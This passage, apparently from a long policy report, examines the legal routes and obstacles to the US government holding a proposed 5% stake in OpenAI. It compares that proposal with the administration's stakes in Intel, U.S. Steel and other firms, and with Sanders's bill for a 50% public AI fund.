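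A donor should not be able to make running a wealth fund part of the Treasury's work by attaching that condition to a gift, because Congress decides what a department's work is. A government lawyer might argue that the donor's request is enough, but that argument seems weak. The Treasury would also have trouble building the diversified portfolio that OpenAI described in April, because the gift law would let it reinvest cash from selling the shares only in government debt.

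Congress also controls the use of money the government receives. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury. The Constitution then forbids withdrawing it without an appropriation, which is legal permission from Congress to spend it.

Gift laws are limited exceptions to the deposit rule. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a department that may keep a gift still needs legal authority to spend it, and officials who spend without that authority violate the Anti-Deficiency Act. The Treasury's gift law lets the secretary spend donations on the department's work, but it is hard to read that as permission to send yearly payments to 342 million people.

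### Why a new federal fund needs a law

Congress could set up Lutnick's fund as a government corporation with its own board and staff. A department could not do this alone, because the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, now in the U.S. Code's *Establishing and acquiring corporations* section, lets an agency establish or acquire a corporation to act for it only if a law specifically authorizes this. Unlike the states, the federal government has no general law for forming corporations, so Congress charters each one separately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations*.

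The act probably would not prevent the government from owning 5% of OpenAI. The Justice Department has interpreted "acquire" as usually meaning to get enough shares to control a company, and OpenAI would keep running its own business rather than act as a federal agency. The act would, however, be an obstacle to creating a new corporation to hold the shares.

A recent dispute shows how strictly the Trump administration interprets the act. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department wanted a nonprofit to run a national semiconductor research center. It chose a committee, which chose the trustees who incorporated the nonprofit, Natcast. The department gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with ready-made bylaws and later agreed to provide Natcast with up to $7.4 billion.

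The Justice Department's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) concluded that Natcast's creation was illegal. Private individuals had signed the papers, but the Commerce Department exercised so much control that it had in effect created Natcast itself. The opinion also cited earlier advice that an agency cannot set up a corporation under a general power to accept gifts. Lutnick's own department had requested the opinion, so he would find it hard to create a similar body for AI shares.

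Officials could avoid the act by keeping the shares in an ordinary Treasury account, but then the limits on gifts and spending would apply. They could also accept a promise of cash instead of shares. In 2000, NASA planned a partnership with the media company Dreamtime, which offered the agency cash payments that would grow with the company's share price. The White House budget office objected that this was practically the same as owning non-voting stock.

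The Justice Department's *Applicability of Government Corporation Control Act to "Gain Sharing Benefit" Agreement* (2000) found in NASA's favor because a right to cash did not make the agency a shareholder. OpenAI could similarly offer payments that track the value of 5% of its stock. That would avoid questions about voting rights but would not allow the government to pass the money on to citizens. NASA had a special law that let it keep its receipts.

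The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank that opposes public stakes in AI companies, argues in *AI* that Congress would have to create the fund, choose an agency to receive and hold the shares, and set rules for investments, sales and payments. That seems right for the proposal as the Financial Times described it.

Congress could design such a fund with or without government voting rights. Sanders's bill would create a seven-member commission and give the government voting rights and seats on company boards, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service report. By contrast, the retirement plan for federal employees owns a great deal of stock, but the law forbids government officials to vote it, and outside investment managers do so instead.

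A law would also make the fund harder for a later president to change. Congress could give its managers fixed terms and limit when they may sell shares, and only Congress could repeal those rules. A president might still be able to replace the managers, since the Supreme Court has recently allowed presidents to remove members of boards that Congress meant to be independent.

### What became of Trump's sovereign wealth fund

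On February 3, 2025, Trump signed an executive order calling for a United States sovereign wealth fund. The order gave the Treasury and commerce secretaries 90 days to produce a plan for the fund's financing, investments and management, including any legislation it needed. The American Action Forum treats this fund as the one OpenAI proposed, but the order came 14 months before OpenAI's paper and did not create a fund.

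Semafor reports that officials abandoned the idea later in 2025 because of concerns about the national debt. The federal government spends far more than it collects, so it would probably have had to borrow money to invest. If the investments earned less than the interest on the debt, taxpayers would have lost money.

This objection applies less to donated shares, because the government would not have to borrow to get them. But keeping them would still have a cost, since the government could instead sell them to reduce its debt. Even if Trump revived his order, it could not charter a corporation or appropriate money to pay citizens.

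### Why Trump accounts could not keep OpenAI's shares

Bessent's version could use accounts that already exist. Congress created Trump accounts in 2025 as a form of individual retirement account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts*. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025) says that charities can give to a group of children, or to every child in the country, and that these gifts do not count toward each child's $5,000 annual limit. OpenAI's business is not a charity, but the OpenAI Foundation might qualify as a donor.

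Shortly before Trump Accounts opened on July 4, 2026, the Treasury Department announced that it would accept large gifts of stock for them. The department's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) limits these gifts to "readily tradable public company stock", so OpenAI's shares do not qualify while the company is private.

SpaceX, which had just gone public, was better placed to donate stock. Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* (2026) reported on June 29 that the administration had discussed a donation with the company. A week later SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, announced that she herself planned to give one share, then worth $165, to each of more than two million children (Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*).

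The children apparently cannot keep SpaceX shares in their accounts. Until the year a child turns 18, a Trump account may hold only low-cost funds that track a broad index of mostly American companies. The IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026), proposed in August, repeats the law's ban on indexes that cover a single industry. Even a fund that tracked only AI companies would be ineligible. Under these rules, someone would have to sell donated shares and put the money into index funds.

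Experts had disagreed about whether the Treasury needed new legislation to accept stock, according to a CNBC report that MEXC republished. One of them, Viswanathan, thought it would need legislation only if it wanted the accounts to hold shares in individual companies.

Suppose OpenAI goes public in 2027 and the foundation gives $50 billion of its shares to Trump accounts. The accounts could not keep the shares unless Congress changed the law, so the shares would be sold and the children would have $50 billion in index funds. They would own a little of OpenAI only if those funds included it. This would be safer than owning 5% of one company, but it would abandon much of Altman's original purpose.

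The children's money would be fairly safe from a later president because it would be in their own accounts. A new administration could stop accepting donated stock, but it couldn't make major changes to existing accounts without Congress.

### How a private trust could avoid Congress

OpenAI could give shares to a trust outside the government, whose trustees would vote the shares, decide when to sell them and pay whomever the founding document named. In 2006, the Justice Department approved a private foundation that would receive $450 million under a settlement of lumber trade disputes with Canada and spend it on causes such as low-income housing and forest management.

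Marshall (2006), in *Application of the Government Corporation Control Act and the Miscellaneous Receipts Act*, concluded that the lumber foundation would not act as a government agency. Private directors would control it, it would not carry out a duty that Congress had given an agency, and the money was best regarded as private. In its Natcast opinion, the Justice Department withdrew some of Marshall's remarks about when an agency creates a corporation, but did not conclude that the foundation had been illegal.

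A trust that OpenAI designed and funded without officials' involvement should be easier to defend. The legal risk would grow if the White House chose the trustees or told them whom to pay. Marshall explains that money can count as government money even if no official touches it, as long as an agency could have accepted it and still controls its use. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act would then require the money to go to the Treasury. The government therefore cannot use a private trust to get the control it would have over a federal fund.

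A private trust would also have trouble paying everyone, because it would have no list of all Americans and federal law keeps tax records confidential. It could ask people to apply, but many would not. It could instead give to children through Trump accounts. A state attorney general could sue the trust for misusing its assets if it were a charity, but voters could not replace the trustees.

### When a gift is not really voluntary

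The Constitution does not stop a company from voluntarily giving its shares to the government, if the government has legal authority to accept them. OpenAI's offer seems to have been voluntary, since Altman's first pitch came long before the delay of GPT-5.6. The constitutional question would be different if an official told a lab it could not release a model or get an export license unless it gave up 5% of its shares.

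The lab could argue that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. The Supreme Court considered a similar demand in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop in some years to support prices. The government argued that growers had accepted this requirement by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed because selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return.

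The government could answer with *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the court allowed it to require safety data from pesticide makers in exchange for permission to sell their products. In *Horne* the court distinguished that case because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are not. Officials could argue that a model capable of cyberattacks is more like a pesticide. But Monsanto's data helped the government judge whether a pesticide was safe, whereas owning 5% of OpenAI would not make its models harder to misuse.

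Cases about building permits support the lab on this point. A local government can demand property from a landowner in return for a permit only if the demand is related and roughly proportionate to the harm from the building. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court applied this rule to demands for money and to landowners who refused the demand. The Court has not decided whether the rule extends to AI models, so a lab could not be sure of winning.

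A forced contribution would also interfere with Congress's power to tax, because officials cannot impose a tax of 5% of a company's shares without Congress, even if they call it a partnership. If they demanded the shares in return for an export license, they would have to explain why this was not a fee, which export control law forbids for license applications. But the same law restricts ordinary court review of licensing decisions, so a threat involving export controls is harder to challenge than most.

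In its Natcast opinion, the administration's own Justice Department relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that "a government official cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". That ruling concerned a regulator accused of pressuring insurers to stop working with a gun rights group, but a lab could make a similar argument if the government pressured it to hand over shares.

Some critics thought the administration had already crossed this line in another industry. Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) argued that it obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel "through an abuse of presidential authority". In June 2026, Semafor suggested that the export controls on Anthropic could become a step toward public ownership if Trump chose to pressure AI companies. But Anthropic got its models back without giving up any shares.

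Coercion would be hard to prove. Officials can make a threat understood without stating it, and a company that gives in has little reason to sue the government it is trying to please. Its shareholders might sue the directors, but they would have to show that the directors acted unreasonably, which is difficult if the alternative was losing the right to sell the company's main product.

A law that forced companies to hand over shares would give the government the authority to take them, but it might still violate the Fifth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service warned in August that companies or their shareholders could challenge Sanders's bill on constitutional grounds, according to IANS.

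### Would the lack of a law stop the administration?

In June 2026, Congress did not seem eager to create the fund. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis called the idea of AI stakes a "head-scratcher", and her colleague John Kennedy said he trusted AI executives "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom", Semafor reported. But lawmakers were willing to consider public investment in other industries. The Senate's defense bill for 2027 would create an account from which the Pentagon could invest up to $500 million in private companies, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026). That account is for buying shares, so it would not provide a way to distribute the returns from donated ones.

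The administration might also accept the shares first and defend its authority later. Congress has given only a handful of agencies the power to own equity, according to CFR's *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, yet the government has acquired stakes through several others. Lawfare notes that officials never publicly explained the legal basis for the Defense Department's investments. For the Intel stake, they could at least cite the CHIPS Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing.

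Someone would have to sue to stop an unauthorized gift, and courts rarely let people sue just because they pay taxes. OpenAI's shareholders would have a better claim because the gift would dilute their holdings. Intel's shareholders have already sued over the government's stake in that company. But OpenAI's largest shareholders have reasons to stay on good terms with the federal government, so the administration might be able to accept and hold the shares without a clear legal basis. Paying a dividend would be riskier because officials who released money from the Treasury without an appropriation would themselves be breaking the law.

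## How does it compare with the stakes the Trump administration has taken in other companies?

By July 2026 the Trump administration had announced about 30 deals that gave the government shares in companies, or rights to shares. In most of them it offered federal money to businesses that wanted help making chips, mining minerals or developing new technology in the United States. OpenAI asked for no money in exchange for its 5%, and its plan promised the returns to citizens, which the earlier deals did not. But the government was also influencing when OpenAI could sell its newest model. The best precedent for that influence over sales is a 2025 deal covering Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales in China, which involved no shares.

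### How the government got 9.9% of Intel

Intel, one of the largest American chipmakers, was struggling in the summer of 2025. The Biden administration had promised it up to $11 billion, mostly under the 2022 CHIPS Act. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration froze the rest to renegotiate. In August, Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign because of his links to China. The two men met at the White House on August 11, and Trump later said he had asked Tan there for 10% of the company.

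TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) describes what followed, based on court papers reported by WIRED. About a week later, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, offered to release $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won in exchange for roughly a tenth of its stock. Shapiro admitted that the board could refuse. But according to a summary prepared for the directors, he warned that refusing "will have consequences" he could not predict, and suggested that a friend in the administration might help Intel with customers. The board found the terms unattractive but approved them within days. Intel's lawyers maintain that the company did negotiate, and won the immediate release of the grants.

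Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, describes the August 22 agreement. The government would pay $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. Intel would issue up to 433.3 million new shares at an average of $20.47 each. This was well below the market price, so the government had a paper gain of about $1.9 billion on the first day (Price and Liedtke, 2025), at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

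The Commerce Department was to get about 63% of the Intel shares when the deal closed. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as Intel received the Secure Enclave money. If some of that money never arrives, the government still gets half of the shares left in escrow for free, and Intel cancels the other half.

The Commerce Department can vote its Intel shares, which some press reports wrongly called non-voting, but it has to support the board's candidates and recommendations on nearly everything. It may vote as it likes on proposals that would break the agreement, make it hard for Intel to comply, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. It has no board seat and no special right to information. Similar terms would suit OpenAI's management well, since the fund would normally have to vote the public's 5% the way the board wanted.

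The government also received five-year warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Commerce can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The warrants make it expensive for Intel's owners to sell the foundry, which the government wants to keep American.

Intel had already won the grants, but the government gave up some rights in return for its shares. It released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant agreement, including conditions on how Intel used the money. Intel announced that the government would also drop its rights to claw back the first $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits.

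### The lawsuit over the Intel deal

The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. A former Pentagon official disagrees in an op-ed that CFR republished from the Financial Times. He or she points out that earlier administrations used this law and similar ones for grants, loans and subsidies, which do not dilute a company's owners, and calls the move to shareholding potentially illegal. The official still thinks equity could be a useful tool if Congress set rules for it. Intel warned its investors that a court or Congress might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

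Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, made that argument in a Delaware court in March when he sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's directors (Paisner, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, 2026). He calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The department moved the case to federal court in April, and Intel has asked the court to dismiss it.

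An OpenAI shareholder would have a weaker claim of extortion than an Intel shareholder, because Altman proposed the stake himself. But OpenAI's directors would have a harder time explaining what the company got for its shares, whereas Intel's directors could cite the $8.9 billion it received. The government could also cite the CHIPS Act in Intel's case, but no comparable law covers AI labs.

### U.S. Steel, MP Materials and the quantum companies

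In June 2025 Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, on condition that the government receive a golden share. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) notes that this share carries vetoes but no conventional economic interest. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop production at a mill in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration made clear that it would use its veto. The government has more say in running U.S. Steel than in running Intel, even though it has no claim on U.S. Steel's profits.

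The Defense Department's deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, looks more like an ordinary investment. *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) lists the terms. On July 10, 2025, the Pentagon said it would buy $400 million of preferred stock, which pays a 7% dividend and can be converted into ordinary shares at $30.03 each. It also received a warrant to buy 11.2 million shares at the same price. If it converted all the preferred stock and exercised the full warrant, it would own about 15% of the company. The Pentagon guaranteed a minimum price for the company's output as well.

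Rare earths go into the magnets in missiles, cars and phones. *The Shareholder State* (Crebo-Rediker, 2026) explains that China controls most of the processing and has restricted exports before. Private investors had little reason to pay for an American alternative when Chinese supplies were cheaper, so the case for public money was strong, whether or not the government should have taken shares in return. The 7% dividend is another difference, since OpenAI's ordinary shares would probably pay the public nothing for years.

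In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced deals with nine quantum computing companies. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to attempt calculations that are impractical on ordinary machines, and they might one day break the encryption that protects banks and phones. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, describes the deals as closer to term sheets than signed agreements.

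Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals for the Council on Foreign Relations, defended the quantum stakes on its podcast. He argued that the private sector was investing too little because nobody knows when the technology will work, and that by choosing nine companies the government was supporting the field rather than favoring one company. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, objected that Alphabet alone was spending almost $1 billion a year on quantum research. His objection is reasonable, and it applies much more strongly to AI labs, which had raised hundreds of billions of dollars privately.

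The Commerce Department has since made this kind of deal fairly routine. On October 22 it signed letters of intent for $389 million in CHIPS Act research awards to four companies, Ehsan reports, and required a minority, non-voting stake from each. The largest award, up to $175 million, would go to Helion, a fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021.

### The 15% cut of chip sales in China

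In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in exchange for the necessary export licenses from the Commerce Department. Rumage's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* discusses such "cuts from business deals" alongside the equity stakes, but neither company gave up any ownership.

No public record shows that the government collected the 15%. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials had not issued a rule for paying it, and the company sold very few of the chips because Beijing discouraged Chinese firms from buying them. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. The government could collect the tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China. Unlike a fee for an export license, a tariff has a basis in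 trade law.

Of these arrangements, the one with Nvidia and AMD should worry an AI lab most. The two companies needed permission to sell a product, not a rescue, and the department that could refuse permission asked for a share of the proceeds. Nobody has reported such a demand on OpenAI, but the same department was testing GPT-5.6 and had just used export controls against Anthropic.

### Who keeps track of the government's shares

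Roytburg counted 30 deals by late July 2026, to which the government had committed roughly $26.7 billion. OpenAI's 5%, at $42.6 billion, would have been worth more than that total. By July 30 the count had risen to 37 deals and $27.6 billion (Hillman, 2026, *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*). The increase apparently came from seven letters of intent with companies in the AI supply chain. *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* (Stoll) lists the companies, which include the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and several startups.

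The latest count is 43 deals with more than 40 companies, worth about $30 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting from late October. The list had by then grown to include a 35% stake in a company competing for oil business in Venezuela. At about the same time, the Cato Institute counted 40, but it counts each company once and leaves out deals by the Development Finance Corporation, an agency that Congress authorized in 2018 to buy shares, mainly for projects abroad. Both totals include deals that are not final, so the government owns shares in fewer companies than either total includes.

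No single official manages these holdings. In July, Commerce had 17 of the deals, Defense seven, the Development Finance Corporation six and Energy two. These add up to 32, so agencies seem to have shared a couple of them. The government publishes no combined list, and the fullest lists come from think tanks. A Treasury spokesperson told Roytburg that agencies report their equity "in different ways". Some of the companies are private and file nothing with the securities regulator.

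In *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*, Henagan (2026) criticizes the budget accounting rules for government stakes in companies. Roytburg writes that the rules treat a share purchase as money spent and have little means of recording returns, so Intel's rise in value appeared in no budget document. There are no official accounts to check Trump's figures against, and his figures have tended to be high. In October, he put the government's stake in GlobalFoundries at more than $2 billion, when Ehsan calculated $1.8 billion.

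After the 2008 financial crisis, the government owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, but under a rescue law with its own inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. It had sold both stakes by about 2013. Hillman said on the podcast that officials now give most of their attention to choosing investments and very little to how they will sell them. A fund for AI shares would need a body to do both, and the administration has not yet created one for the shares it already has.

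A letter on the Senate Energy Committee's website asks Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to examine the government's stakes in mining companies, including how agencies handle being both investor and regulator.

### How OpenAI's offer differs

| | What the government gave | What it received | Under what authority | Did the company need help? | Was the government regulating its main product? |
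|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion in grants already awarded | 9.9% of the shares, plus warrants | CHIPS Act, disputed in court | Yes | Only in part, through export controls |
| U.S. Steel | Approval of its sale | Vetoes, but no share of profits | National security review of foreign purchases | It needed approval, and wanted Nippon's investment | No, but it was reviewing the sale |
| MP Materials | $400 million and a guaranteed price | Preferred stock and a warrant, up to about 15% | Mainly the Defense Production Act | Yes, against cheap Chinese supplies | Not closely |
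| Quantum companies | Promised research funding | Minority stakes, mostly not final | Apparently the CHIPS Act | Probably, though some are large and rich | Only in part, through export controls |
| Nvidia and AMD | Export licenses | A promise of 15% of some Chinese revenue | None clearly identified | No, only permission to sell | Yes |
| OpenAI (proposed) | Nothing officially | Up to 5% of the shares | A new law, if citizens are to be paid | It was losing money but could still raise it | Yes, informally |

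Hillman judges government stakes by whether the industry is strategically important and whether private investors are failing to fund it. MP Materials easily meets both criteria, but OpenAI meets only the first. It had raised $122 billion in March, and several other American labs could have replaced it if it had vanished. According to Rebecca Patterson, his other host, Hillman has called the OpenAI proposal closer to political insurance than industrial policy.

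Mallaby thinks OpenAI needed more help than it appeared to. He believes Altman wanted to make a stock listing easier by signaling to investors that the government would act as the company's chief salesperson. As an example, he cited a New York Times report that Lutnick had called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to urge them to consider Intel's chips. Shapiro had hinted at this benefit before the board agreed to the deal. The reported calls are the best evidence that a government stake can benefit the company that gives it up, though nobody has shown that Altman had this in mind.

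But Lutnick could promote Intel because the government owned no comparable stake in its competitors. Under Altman's plan, the public would own 5% each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so if Lutnick steered a customer to one of them, he would often be taking business from another. If Altman wanted the treatment Intel got, he would have done better to offer a stake in OpenAI alone.

### Does Intel's gain show that such stakes pay?

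When news of OpenAI's proposal broke on July 2, Intel's shares were up nearly 400% since the government's purchase. Axios wrote that the stake "appears to have paid off", but noted that chip stocks had risen broadly. Trump told CNBC the same day, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." Even at Intel's record closing price of $140.94 on June 22, the government's shares were worth $61 billion, a gain of $52 billion.

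Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, reports that Intel's share price then fell 29% on October 30, the day after the company published a forecast for the next quarter, and closed at $56.28 a week later. By November 27 it was at $57.40, which made the government's 433.3 million shares worth almost $25 billion. The government is still ahead by about $16 billion on paper, or $47 for each American. Almost $2 billion of that comes from its initial discount on the shares.

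The government could not have sold its Intel shares at their peak price. Its agreement with the company barred it from selling any for a year after the deal closed in late August 2025, and after that allowed sales only through broad public offerings. It could have sold some in September or October 2026, when the price was still far above November's, but no source reports that it did. Selling a large block would also have pushed the price down and suggested that the government had lost confidence in a company it was trying to support.

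Much of the rise and fall in Intel's share price had little to do with who owned the shares. Two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, also reached records in June, and by early November they had lost 60% and 55% of their value, compared with 60% for Intel. Nvidia bought Intel shares at $23.28 each in a deal that closed in December 2025, and by early November it had more than doubled its money. Intel's own recovery clearly mattered too, since its shares beat the main index of chip stocks by a wide margin up to the summer, as Mallaby noted. Its data center revenue was up 78% in the latest quarter. Lutnick's calls may have contributed, but it is hard to tell how much.

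Intel is also only one holding, about 30% of the roughly $30 billion portfolio, and people cite it because it went up. Nobody publishes a return for the rest. An earlier New York Times analysis, reprinted in RSN's *$10 Billion and Counting*, found that many of the companies faced financial difficulties and that some might take years to become profitable.

Even a reliable return on the whole portfolio would not settle much about OpenAI's proposal. The government gave up money and waived conditions for its Intel shares, so it makes sense to ask whether it got a good price. A donated stake would cost the Treasury nothing to acquire and would show a profit at any price above zero. The gift could still hurt the public if officials went easier on OpenAI to protect the value of the shares, and we can't predict whether they would from Intel's share price.

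Intel gives some idea of how a public stake shrinks. In August 2026 the company prepared to sell $15 billion of new stock, then raised the amount to $20 billion, partly to pay for its delayed Ohio factory. According to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026), Tan called Lutnick beforehand, and Lutnick approved the sale but chose not to buy any stock. The sale reduced the government's stake below 9.9%. Intel had not sold stock this way since 1971. OpenAI raises money far more often, so a 5% stake in OpenAI would probably shrink faster.

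## Why 5%, and not 50% or a tax?

On June 18, 2026, two weeks before the Financial Times reported Altman's 5% proposal, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half of every large American AI company and keep that share from shrinking. Once a company is profitable, even the existing 21% federal corporate income tax gives the government more than five times as much of its profit as 5% of the shares would. Shares do have advantages over a tax, mostly before a company becomes profitable.

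### What Sanders's bill would do

The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers AI data centers, the chips and computers that go into them, advanced robotics, and AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that level in 2023. A company qualifies if it takes in more than $200 million a year from these activities. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Nvidia, Tesla, Waymo and Dell among the companies that would have to pay. Reason also writes that the $200 million includes money from all sources, but the bill counts only receipts from the AI businesses.

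Under Sanders's plan, each company would create new shares and give them to the Treasury until the government held 50%. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. The new shares would match the existing classes, so the government would get shares with extra votes where founders hold them. The company would also owe the fund one share for every share it later issued to investors or employees. This would keep the government's stake at 50% unless the fund sold some shares, whereas Altman's 5% would shrink with each funding round.

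Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI, and the government would take shares only in the AI part. That avoids giving the public half of Google's advertising business, but the separation would be very hard. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) compares it to separating online from offline business in 1998. The text also forbids any company with another line of business from holding an AI company. If that includes minority stakes, Amazon would have to sell its shares in OpenAI.

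A seven-person commission would vote the public's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. With half of the votes, it could block anything that needs a majority. It could not quite pass a measure alone, but it would usually win because some shareholders never vote. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do this at the expense of profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

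The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan, but under the text the minority party would only be consulted, and only on five of the seven seats. However, no more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

Sanders got the idea from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Their 2025 law review article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, proposed a one-time tax on AI companies payable in shares. Sanders went much further than the professors, who did "not envision a controlling interest" for the public, but they have since defended his bill.

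### Where the $1,000 would come from

The $7 trillion estimate and the $1,000 payment come from a press release by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and not from the bill. The arithmetic is sound, since a 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of 342 million people. The payment would be annual, so Reason's headline overstates it twelvefold. A 5% levy on the same companies would create a $700 billion fund, which could pay each person about $102 a year at the same dividend rate.

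The $7 trillion is less certain, because it implies that the AI businesses are worth $14 trillion and the press release does not list the companies it counts. Any figure for Google's AI division is a guess. The payment isn't guaranteed either. The text authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, but Congress would have to approve the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of checks.

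The fund would also need $350 billion a year in cash. Raising that from dividends on half of the shares would require the companies to pay out $700 billion a year, far more than they pay now. Under the bill, payments may not require the fund to sell shares, but the commission could choose to sell. Axios reported a stricter rule that bars the fund from selling at all, which would make the payment close to impossible.

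Two supporters, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence, or borrow against them. That seems too hopeful. A fund that started with 50% of the companies and sold 5% of its holding every year would own about 30% after ten years, and could no longer block a majority by itself. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) makes the same objection in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* and warns that sales might eventually leave no revenue.

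### Objections to the bill

The bill calls its levy an excise tax, meaning a tax on an activity, but shareholders could argue that it seizes their property. They could also call it a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected lawsuits on both grounds. They answered doubts about taxes paid in goods by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

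The oyster case is weaker support than it looks. Maryland took a tenth of the shells, not half. In *Horne*, the 2015 raisin case, the Court also set the oyster case apart because wild oysters originally belonged to the state. Sanders's bill declares AI a "public resource" built from humanity's collective work, which might help the government argue that AI is more like oysters than raisins. But companies built the models with private money, and a court could easily decide that this makes the shares private property, like the raisins.

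Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly objects to the comparison with Alaska's and Norway's funds. Those funds hold money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, Thomson Reuters reports, whereas Sanders would take shares in private companies. The bill's supporters answer that AI companies trained their models on the public's writing, pictures and conversations without asking. That is a reasonable argument for paying the public something, but it does not show that the right amount is half, or that only Americans should receive it, since people all over the world produced the training data.

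The bill would probably do the most damage to new investment. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a company that the fund half owns. The company becomes $1 billion more valuable, but half of that increase goes to the fund, because the company has to give the fund a free share for each one it sells. The private owners together put in $1 billion and gain $500 million. If the bill had applied to OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March, private owners would have lost $61 billion to the fund, more than Altman's entire 5% gift. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to stay below $200 million in sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz called any prediction about investment speculative and thought AI was lucrative enough to withstand their tax, but they did not propose a 50% rate.

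Analysts who spoke to The Center Square predicted that companies would move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its legal home if most of its shareholders stayed the same, unless it had substantial business in its new country. Collecting half of a company founded in London or Toronto would be much harder.

The tax would cost pension funds and retirement accounts some money, because they own AI stocks, so Axios asks whether it would hurt the people it is supposed to help. But the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the stock that households hold, and everyone would get the same payment, so most people would gain more than they lost if the companies kept their value.

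That condition matters because Reason argues that directors allowed to act against a company's financial interests would ruin the fund that depends on that company. The danger seems real but overstated, since financial solvency is one of the directors' five goals. American Action Forum objects that representatives with the same instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies, even though competition law normally keeps one person from serving on two rival boards. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this.

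Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that Altman's plan would give politicians more room for abuse. They call a voluntary arrangement "simply another form of corruption", in which companies give the president shares so that he will delay regulation. They think the public would get non-voting shares on privately negotiated terms that a later administration could undo. Under the bill, the commission would publish its votes, commissioners could not own AI stocks, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. Those are better safeguards than any in the reports of Altman's talks, though the limit on removal may not survive in court, given the Supreme Court's recent decisions on independent boards.

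### The bill's prospects and Karp's prediction

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. In August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no action since June 18, when the Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

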